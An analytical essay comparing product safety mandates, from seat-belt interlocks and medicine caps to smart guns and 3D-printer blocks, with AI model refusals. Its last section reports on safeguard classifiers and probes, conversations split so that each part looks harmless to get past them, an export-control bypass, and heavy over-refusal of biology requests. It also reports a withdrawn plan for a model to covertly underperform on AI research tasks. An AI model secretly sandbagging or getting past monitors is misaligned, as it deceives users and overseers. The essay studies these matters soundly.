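Researchers usually measure a law's effect by comparing places that have it with similar places that don't. New Jersey's law ruled out that comparison within the United States, because a delivery to a dealer in any state could have started New Jersey's ban. Gun owners therefore had the same reason to protest against a shop in Maryland as against one in Newark.

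Comparing the years before and after the repeal does not give much better evidence. Between 2002 and 2019, fingerprint sensors became ordinary parts of phones, which made them cheaper and more familiar. A patent on a lock from the late 1990s, such as the one in iGun's shotgun, would have expired at about the time of the repeal. Kloepfer also had several years to improve his prototype. Any of these changes could have helped bring smart pistols to market in the 2020s. And with only three small companies, one determined founder makes a large difference to the trend.

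The evidence rules out the claim that New Jersey's law scared gun makers away from a product that was on its way to success. Colt had stopped work before the law passed, Smith & Wesson and FN continued after it, and iGun found few buyers for a shotgun that the law did not cover. But the law did give opponents a reason to threaten the first dealers, and it probably delayed sales of the iP1 by most of a year. *Technologies of Violence* is more critical, calling the law a "catastrophic failure" as an incentive, though it says the law's share of the blame is difficult to measure. A reasonable guess is that without the mandate Americans could have bought a smart gun somewhat earlier, but few would have done so.

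Sales figures from the three companies could change that guess. If a $995 pistol sells well now that no ban depends on it, the mandate probably hurt the technology more than the early market research suggests. If it sells poorly for several years in states where nobody threatens the dealers, weak demand will seem the better explanation.

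## Which other built-in restrictions lasted, and which were withdrawn?

No other state offers a comparison for New Jersey's law, but American governments have required built-in restrictions and safeguards on several other products. The rules for cars, medicine bottles and phones are old enough that their outcomes are clear. In 2025 and 2026, legislators passed new requirements for pistols and 3D printers, and those laws are still in court or waiting to take effect.

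### A car that would not start without a belt

From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, required an ignition interlock on every new car of the 1974 model year. The engine would start only if the people in front had fastened their seat belts or pulled them out more than four inches. NHTSA wanted airbags and chose the interlock as a stopgap once it knew they would be late. It had already tried a buzzer and a light, which drivers defeated by buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

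NHTSA did very little testing first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review requested by Congress, found only one earlier study funded by NHTSA, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with a buzzer and 56 per cent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

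At first, the interlock raised belt use much more in privately owned cars than the rental study suggested it would. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. In NHTSA's own count in 19 cities, the figures were 67 and 28 per cent. Any tendency for people with newer cars to be more careful can't explain much of the difference, because drivers of 1972 cars with the same buzzer wore belts nearly as often as drivers of 1973 cars.

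The gain shrank as owners disconnected the device. In some cars they only had to unplug it, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Carmakers had about six months' notice, and the system had faults. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and the button for overriding a faulty interlock sometimes failed too. Most drivers also hadn't accepted the aim of getting them to wear seat belts. Only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore them at the time, according to Marist Poll.

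In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring seat-belt interlocks or continuous buzzers, and it let owners and dealers remove existing interlocks. NHTSA instead required a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers watched rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the new reminder wore belts, against 12.8 per cent of drivers with none. The National Academies found the prohibition still in force thirty years later, so the reaction to one unpopular restriction had also kept NHTSA from requiring milder ones.

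Belt use rose mainly after states passed laws requiring people to wear belts, and it had reached 75 per cent by the time of the Transportation Research Board's review. It was 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt and 69 per cent in the others. Laws that fined drivers therefore achieved more than the interlock built into the car. The laws also had advantages the interlock lacked, since belts had become more comfortable and people were more convinced that they worked.

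### Medicine caps that children struggle to open

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 let the federal government require child-resistant packaging for dangerous household products. The requirement covered aspirin from 1972 and most oral prescription drugs from 1974, and it applied to every company or pharmacy selling them.

The federal test for child-resistant packaging limits both how many children can open a package and how many adults can't. Testers give the package to children aged about four. At least 85 per cent of them must fail to open it in five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must still have failed after a demonstration and another five minutes. At least 90 per cent of adults must be able to open and close it. A medicine cap can therefore pass even if one child in five opens it. The same cap would have failed a standard like New Jersey's original one for smart guns, which,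 read literally, allowed no unauthorized user to fire the gun.

Child-resistant caps have the best evidence of any case here, because researchers could compare products under the rule with products outside it. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, emergency-room visits by children under five who had swallowed harmful regulated products fell from 5.7 per 1,000 children in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978. The rate for unregulated products rose from 1.8 to 1.9. If the rate for regulated products had risen by the same proportion, it would have been about 6.0 in 1978, so the packaging may have cut visits by roughly 43 per cent. Some of that reduction could have come from parents taking more care with products they had heard warnings about.

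The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) report *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimated that child-resistant caps on aspirin and prescription medicine had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. CPSC staff adjusted for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people took. They estimated that the caps on aspirin prevented up to 0.88 deaths a year per million children under five, or at most 15 deaths a year among the roughly 17 million American children of that age.

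An adult who finds child-resistant caps difficult can ask the pharmacist for an ordinary one, according to the CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives*. This must weaken the protection in some homes, but it also gives people with arthritis a lawful alternative, so they have less reason to oppose the rule. Pharmacists have weakened the protection more. In one area, nearly a third of pharmacies surveyed did not dispense prescriptions in the required containers. In 2004, American emergency departments still treated about 86,000 child poisonings, and roughly 55 per cent involved products that were already required to have child-resistant packaging.

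### Phones that a thief cannot reactivate

An activation lock ties a phone to its owner's account. If a thief erases a stolen phone, it will not work again until someone enters the owner's password, which the maker's server checks. Of the restrictions that lasted, this one is the closest to a smart gun because it distinguishes the owner from everyone else.

In August 2014, California's governor signed a law requiring such a lock on smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state. The lock has to be on by default, but the owner can switch it off, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014). Minnesota's law, passed a few months before California's, did not require the lock to be on by default. Kopytoff (2014) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, had been publicly criticising phone makers for doing too little about theft. Thefts of phones and similar devices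 made up half of the city's robberies, according to KCET.

Phone makers hardly resisted California's law once it had passed. FindLaw reported that all the major ones chose to meet its requirements nationwide. Apple and Samsung already had locks on some phones, so California was making a working feature standard, whereas New Jersey had tried to bring smart guns into existence.

The number of phone thefts in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*. The whole fall came before California's kill-switch law took effect, though people often credit the law with it. Locks that phone makers had already introduced may have contributed, and makers may have introduced them sooner because they expected legislation. Nobody can say how much the locks contributed without comparing phone thefts with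 thefts of things that have no lock. The research that the law's supporters relied on in 2014 also had critics, and Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* called the law "largely based on nonsense".

There is still a good argument for making the lock the default, because a thief usually can't tell whether a phone is locked until he has taken it. If he can sell an unlocked phone for $200 and a locked one for $40 in parts, he can expect an average of $160 when a quarter of phones are locked but only $56 when nine in ten are. Each locked phone therefore slightly protects people who never turned on their own lock. Smart guns could deter thieves in the same way, but only once they made up a large share of the guns people own, which would take decades.

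A phone's activation lock is also less demanding for its owner than a smart gun. It matters only after someone has erased the phone, so it doesn't get in the way when the owner needs to make a call. An owner who forgets the password can usually recover it, and a thief can't tamper with the maker's server by taking the phone apart. But the server raises the worry that someone other than the owner might disable phones remotely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone kill switch* quoted Adi Kamdar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as saying "Technology is fast; the law is slow" in its discussion of the law's possible constitutional drawbacks.

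### A deadline for every carmaker

Technology-forcing regulation requires performance that no product on sale can yet deliver, in the hope that companies will find a way to comply. The Clean Air Act of 1970 did this on a far larger scale than New Jersey's smart gun law. Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by the same amount by the 1976 model year. No carmaker had a system that could do it. Companies faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that exceeded the limits.

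The carmakers asked for the one-year extension that the act allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency refused, a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough that manufacturers put catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases, on most of their 1975 cars. After further postponements, the original 90 per cent cut took effect for hydrocarbons in 1980, five years late, and for carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress relaxed the 90 per cent cut required for nitrogen oxides.

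New Jersey's mandate was triggered by the first delivery of a smart gun, which gave rival gun makers a reason to block that delivery. If the mandate had instead taken effect on a fixed date, blocking a competitor would not have stopped it. A reluctant gun maker could still have developed its own lock or lobbied for more time. Carmakers, who faced a fixed deadline, developed their own technology and also lobbied for more time.

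A fixed date has a weakness too, because the government must be willing to enforce it even if the whole industry misses it. Few people can have expected the federal government to shut down American car production in 1975, and the carmakers bargained with that in mind.

An availability trigger can also work, as California had shown a few years earlier. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had certified two devices. In 1964 the board certified four, all from companies that didn't make cars. The carmakers had said they needed longer, but they fitted their own controls to their 1966 models. The device makers had no car buyers to lose, so a consumer boycott like the one against Smith & Wesson would not have hurt them. New Jersey's trigger depended on a gun maker and a gun shop, whose customers were the people most likely to object.

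Companies also develop new products when a rule guarantees them customers. *Technologies of Violence* gives the example of wheelchair lifts at public swimming pools. Once federal disability law required the lifts, firms developed new and often cheaper models because they knew pools would have to buy them.

Drivers had less reason to hate a catalytic converter than an interlock, because the converter didn't stop the car from starting. Some owners still removed it, or ruined it by using leaded petrol, which was cheaper.

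### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

A small illegal part can make certain semi-automatic pistols, which normally fire once per trigger pull, fire continuously. California, Maryland, Connecticut and New York have passed laws against selling pistols that are easy to convert, according to the Post Journal's *Second amendment groups sue New York over 'Glock' handgun ban* (2026). The laws mainly target Glock. Gun groups suing New York say Glock pistols make up about 65 per cent of the American handgun market, according to Vielkind's *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026).

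These laws require a form of tamper resistance. New York's covers pistols that a person can alter to fire automatically "by hand or with common household tools", and the state police must decide which models qualify. Owners can keep the pistols they have, and police forces can still buy them. Because the rule concerns the design, an owner who never wanted automatic fire should notice no difference in a redesigned pistol, provided it is as reliable as the old one, whereas a smart gun's lock can prevent its owner from firing.

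| State | Start of the sales ban | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 July 2026 | A judge refused in July to halt it |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026, for newly made pistols | A judge blocked it on 30 September |
| Maryland | 1 January 2027 | A judge refused in October to block it |
| New York | After the state police list the models | Gun groups sued in August |

The NRA (2025) and other groups sued over California's Glock ban three days after the governor signed it, and the Justice Department (2026) brought its own case on the day the ban began. A judge denied the department's motion to halt the ban (Edwards, 2026). In Connecticut, Glock and the NSSF won a temporary block.

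According to Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, the Connecticut judge wrote that the state had not adequately explained why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation when an identical one made a day later did. Legislators usually exempt existing products to make a new rule easier to accept, but here the exemption counted against the law. Few other products raise this problem, because the Constitution doesn't protect a right to own them.

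Glock has redesigned its pistols and gone to court. In 2025, about when California passed its law, it announced new models with internal changes. Sam Levy of Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, told Vielkind he hoped the laws would put economic pressure on manufacturers to update their designs, which is the aim of technology forcing. But a company has to understand a rule to design around it, and Glock says it asked Connecticut officials whether certain pistols broke the law and got no clear answer, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

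In November, Glock and other manufacturers sued Maryland as well. They claim in their complaint that California's law costs one of them, Shadow Systems, 11 per cent of its business and nearly $3.8 million a year in revenue, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026). California's ban had been in force for less than five months, so the annual figure presumably includes a projection, and a company suing over such a law has a reason to estimate high. It is too early for good evidence on whether the bans reduce shootings with converted pistols.

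### Printers that must recognise a gun part

In May 2026, New York passed the first law requiring 3D printers to block gun parts. A panel of experts will write standards for software that compares each design with a library of firearm parts and rejects close matches. According to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), the requirement will start no earlier than 2029, and later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready.

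California followed with AB 2047, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September along with nine other gun bills listed in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). An earlier version would have made manufacturers vouch for each printer model by March 2029 and made it a crime to knowingly disable the block, according to the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The final version has no fixed start date. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement by Moms Demand Action, which campaigned for the bill, explains that nothing happens until ASTM International, a body that writes technical standards, publishes one for blocking technology. The state then has two years to adopt its own rules, and manufacturers get more time after that. If ASTM published in mid-2027 and the state used its full two years, no printer would need the block before mid-2029.

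This is another availability trigger, but it depends on a standard rather than a sale. No manufacturer can set it off by selling a better printer, so no shop has to fear being the first to sell one. However, printer companies can help write ASTM's standards, and those that dislike the law have little reason to hurry the work.

People in the industry disagree about whether the software can work. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching technology, said that geometric search is mature and ready for the job. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said "it's not going to work", although his association supports both laws. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) makes the deeper objection that a gun part differs from an innocent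 one in purpose, but often not in shape. Software that checks only geometry may be unable to tell a barrel from a tube.

A 3D printer is a general-purpose tool, so nearly everything people make with it is harmless. If one print job in 10,000 were a gun part and the software wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest, it would stop about 100 ordinary objects for every attempted gun part. The software also has to examine every design. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) attacks this as surveillance and warns of risks to free speech. Of these restrictions, the printer block most resembles an AI model's refusal, since it depends on what the user asks for, not who is asking.

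California's 3D printer law exempts printers already in use (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million 3D printers in the world. Anyone who wants to print a gun can keep an old printer.

### What the lasting restrictions have in common

In the table below, the "lawful holder" is the person who bought the product legally. New Jersey's 2002 law is in the last row for comparison.

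| Restriction | Who benefits | Who pays | Does the lawful holder want it off? | How easily it comes off | All sellers bound at once? | Old stock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | The driver and front passenger | Car buyers, in money and nuisance | Often | Very easily | Yes | Older cars, for years | Withdrawn |
| Medicine caps | Small children | Buyers, in effort | Sometimes | On request, at the pharmacy | Yes | Gone within months | Lasted |
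| Phone locks | Owners and other possible victims | Mostly phone makers | Seldom | Easily for the owner, hard for a thief | Yes, in California | Gone within a few years | Lasted |
| Car emission limits | Everyone who breathes the air | Car buyers | Sometimes | With a mechanic's help | Yes | Older cars, for years | Lasted, with delays |
| Convertible-pistol bans | The public | Gun makers and dealers | Seldom | Depends on the new design | Yes, within each state | Existing pistols, for decades | In court |
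| Printer blocks | The public | Printer makers and users | Probably often | Unknown | Yes, within each state | Existing printers, for years | Not yet in force |
| New Jersey smart guns | Children and others in the home | Handgun buyers | Often, under a mandate | Cheaply, on one model | Only after the first delivery | Existing guns, for decades | Replaced |

Binding all sellers at once seems to help a restriction last, because no seller can then be punished for adopting it first. All three restrictions that lasted applied to every seller. But the interlock also applied to every carmaker, and Congress withdrew it within about a year. The emission limits applied to the same industry in the same decade and lasted, even though they were far harder to meet.

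The clearest difference between the restrictions that lasted and those that were withdrawn is how much they interfere with lawful use. The interlock could stop an innocent driver from leaving home, and a smart gun might not fire when its owner needed it. A catalytic converter works without the driver doing anything, and a phone's activation lock has no effect until someone erases the phone. Some people find medicine caps a daily nuisance, but they can refuse them. Neither the interlock rule nor New Jersey's ban gave buyers of new products a lawful way to refuse.

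It also matters whether a restriction is aimed at the lawful holder or at someone else. A parent can open the medicine and a phone's owner can turn off the lock, but a child or a thief usually can't, so the restriction still protects against them. The interlock was meant to control the driver, who could unplug it. Smart guns are more like the restrictions that lasted, since most owners don't want a child or a thief to fire their gun. The mandate failed anyway, which suggests that the risk that the gun would reject its owner and the lack of choice mattered more.

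Whether a restriction benefits the people who must use it doesn't reliably predict whether it lasts. The interlock mainly benefited drivers, but they hated it and it was withdrawn. Exhaust controls lasted even though they mostly benefited other people. The older products people still own affect how soon a rule does any good more than whether it survives. Child-resistant caps could reach nearly every medicine cabinet within months, but a smart gun mandate would have left older pistols in homes for decades.

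These conclusions rest on only five cases with a settled outcome, counting New Jersey's, of which three lasted and two did not. If a coin toss decided whether a yes-or-no factor was present in each case, that factor would match all five outcomes one time in 32. With six such factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about one in six, and with twenty it is nearly a half. The factors that seem to fit best here, interference with lawful use and the freedom to refuse, were also chosen after looking at the outcomes. More cases, such as the limiter that Nvidia put on some graphics cards to discourage cryptocurrency mining, would help only if they were not chosen for being famous successes or failures.

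## What does the record imply for AI models that refuse requests?

The restrictions that lasted on phones, medicine bottles and car exhausts either seldom blocked lawful uses or let people opt out. By contrast, an AI model's refusals turn away some legitimate users, who usually can't switch them off. But the company running a hosted model can measure and correct the model's mistakes after release, which a gun maker could hardly do.

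### How a hosted model blocks a request

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several layers of restriction. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation as it happens and stop the main model from responding if they detect misuse. The company also searches past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal.

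When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability, according to Anthropic's technical documentation. At launch, Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

A smart gun has no equivalent to this rerouting, because a lock that fails to recognise the owner can only stay shut. When a weaker model answers instead, someone with a simple question loses little, but a scientist who needs the stronger model's abilities loses a great deal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and two months later it still described the model as unusable for professional biology research.

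Customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, including ones spread across many requests. It says it will not train models on this data and will log every time an employee looks at it. Biofire's pistol, by contrast, sends no data to its maker.

Anthropic had also planned for Fable 5 to recognise requests to help develop advanced AI and become less effective at them without telling the user, as it explained in the technical document published with the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the day after the launch that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop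 this kind of refusal altogether (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

A hidden limit resembles the fault in FN's prototype pistol, whose lock jammed open without any sign to the owner. In both cases the user relies on something that no longer works as expected. Hidden limits also keep developers from learning about false rejections, because users don't report the ones they haven't noticed.

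### What the classifier studies measured

Anthropic's researchers have published two detailed studies of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer as it appeared. They wrote rules describing harmful and acceptable content, generated artificial examples from them, and trained the classifiers on the examples. The system refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic and required 23 per cent more computing.

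Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past this design with conversations in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. The researchers replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to decide with less compute which conversations needed a close reading.

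Their solution was a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation looks. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a harmless answer flagged.

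If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of live traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it affect users. The probe flagged 5.5 per cent of the traffic as suspicious and passed it to the classifier. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all requests, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe flagged.

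The researchers also paid people to attack each version. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (request and answer classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
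| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in computation is easy to believe. If the original design still added 23 per cent to the computation required, the newest would add less than 1 per cent. The new design contributed less to the fall in false rejections than the headline figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38 per cent came before they added the probe.

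The evidence that the newest design is harder to defeat is also weaker than it looks. If the newest design failed as often as the two-classifier design, testers would have found between three and four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average. They would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, attacks succeeded about 1.4 per cent of the time against the best probe on its own, and less often when the researchers paired it with a classifier, because the two make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The test also used recorded attacks, so attackers couldn't adapt to the new defence. Evaluators still get past the safeguards on leading models when they have enough time and skill.

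Even so, these studies report counts of both kinds of error from hundreds of thousands of trials, which buyers of smart guns never had. Like the makers of smart guns, Anthropic produced the figures about its own product, but it published enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

A filter that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9 per cent of its blocks are correct.

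If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*)

Catching every harmful request would barely change the result, because the filter would make 1,000 correct blocks and still make 9,990 wrong ones. Reducing *w* helps far more, as the second row below shows. The third row gives the result for the same improved filter on a much rarer kind of misuse.

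| Harmful requests per million | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.05% | About 10 | 500 | 2% |

Requests for serious help with a biological weapon are presumably closer to the third row than the first. Most of the people blocked by a filter against them will be innocent, however good the filter is, and the developer has to decide whether the rare correct block justifies the mistaken ones. Anthropic decided it does, on the grounds that misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

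False rejections usually do less harm in AI than in guns. If a model refuses a nurse's question about a drug dose, the nurse can rephrase it or look in a reference book, but an owner whose pistol rejects them during an attack has no second chance. Most AI products can therefore tolerate a false rejection rate that would be unacceptable in a gun. The difference in harm is smaller when people rely on a model during an emergency or for work no other tool can do.

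Anthropic deliberately accepted many false rejections when it launched Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being dangerous, a zone it calls the safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained it, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November a newer model, Fable 5.2, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards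 that Anthropic says are just as strong.

Cutting the example's wrong blocks by 85 per cent would leave about 1,500. If the filter still caught 950 harmful requests, the share of blocks that were correct would rise from 9 to 39 per cent. No smart gun maker achieved a comparable improvement in two months. To reduce false rejections, a maker needed new parts and another round of test firing.

A provider can also use a less accurate detector without refusing anyone if it lets the model answer and reviews the conversation later. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to have it assess the conversation. The model gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially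 harmful, 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, and 1 per cent of harmless conversations.

A detector with a 78 per cent catch rate would flag 780 harmful requests among the million above, along with 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers can manage a list like this because they can start with the highest priorities and no legitimate user loses an answer. The 78 per cent measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed. Later review cannot take back a dangerous answer, so it suits a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks better than a single request for a poison recipe.

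### Repairs after release, and rivals without the filter

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep the model from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

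When a security researcher defeated the lock on Armatix's pistols in 2017, the company had no comparable way to repair those it had already sold. But the repair to Fable 5 made the classifier flag harmless coding requests more often. Customers also went nearly three weeks without a product they had been using, because of an order addressed to its maker. Some gun owners had feared that kind of loss from a remote switch.

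A user whom a hosted AI model refuses can try another company's model, or download one and strip out its refusals, just as a buyer who dislikes smart guns can choose an ordinary pistol. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability in one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if its findings are right, blocking those requests on Fable 5 did little to keep anyone from getting the answers.

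Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people switch to another model after a refusal, so the share of misuse that a filter prevents rather than moves elsewhere is unknown. In the example, the filter would have prevented all 950 harmful requests if no rival could do the task, but only 380 if users took 60 per cent of them to a rival that answered.

Refusals should do the most good when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, and less good as other models gain the same ability. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses rests on similar reasoning. A bypass scores low on one of the scale's four criteria, capability gain, if people could already get the same help from other tools, including weaker models. The other three criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

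Developers also have a commercial reason to worry about customers switching to competitors. When customers boycotted Smith & Wesson, they could buy from many other gun makers. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it probably keeps some customers who would otherwise leave, though that too is a guess, with no figures to support it.

### Verified users

Some developers loosen their refusals for vetted users. This makes the restriction work more like the lock on a smart gun, which releases only for authorised users. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

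Anthropic said in 2025 that its employees manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions. It considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, and it still blocks some requests from institutions it has approved. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

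These programmes could prevent many wrong blocks because people who ask alarming questions for good reasons are often professionals. Suppose 60 per cent of the 9,990 wrongly blocked requests in the example came from biologists and security engineers whom the provider could verify. Exempting them would leave about 4,000 wrong blocks and raise the share of blocks that were correct from 9 to 19 per cent, as long as nobody who sent harmful requests passed the vetting.

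Programs that give approved users an unrestricted model share the smart gun's weaknesses. Someone who steals a researcher's password may get the unrestricted model, just as a thief who has the ring that unlocks a smart gun can fire it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal forums for leaked credentials. An approved user may also intend harm, as a gun's owner may, but a provider can at least monitor approved accounts and withdraw access.

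The export-control order in June imposed a rule about identity before anyone had enrolled the users, so Fable 5 had to stay locked for everyone, as a smart gun with no list of owners would. Building such a list takes time. In August, Anthropic had only begun to enroll participants in a programme for life-science professionals that it was developing with the US government. Until then, biologists and chemists had to use its weaker models. Manual vetting also favours people at established institutions over independent researchers and small companies, who may have equally good reasons to ask.

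### The Defense Department's objection

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's restrictions on its use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still barred the department from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. By mid-February the department was threatening to cut Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

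Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused. In early March the department declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which drew on the court's opinion. Built In reported that President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology and that Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

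The department denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Amodei said that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 per cent of the department's potential uses, PPC Land reported. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

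If both sides meant what they said, the two limits should have had almost no effect on the department's work. But even a narrowly written limit can block a permitted operation if the people or systems applying it misjudge the case. A federal appeals court took that risk seriously when it upheld the department's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Police officers similarly feared that smart guns would fail unexpectedly when they needed them.

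Anthropic's argument was also about reliability, since it doubted that a model could choose targets safely. The two sides disagreed about whether it was worse for a model to act when it shouldn't or to stop when it should act, and about who should decide. The disputed limits, though, were contract terms, which are rules for the user. Anthropic could have built them into the model as well, but the department objected to the terms themselves.

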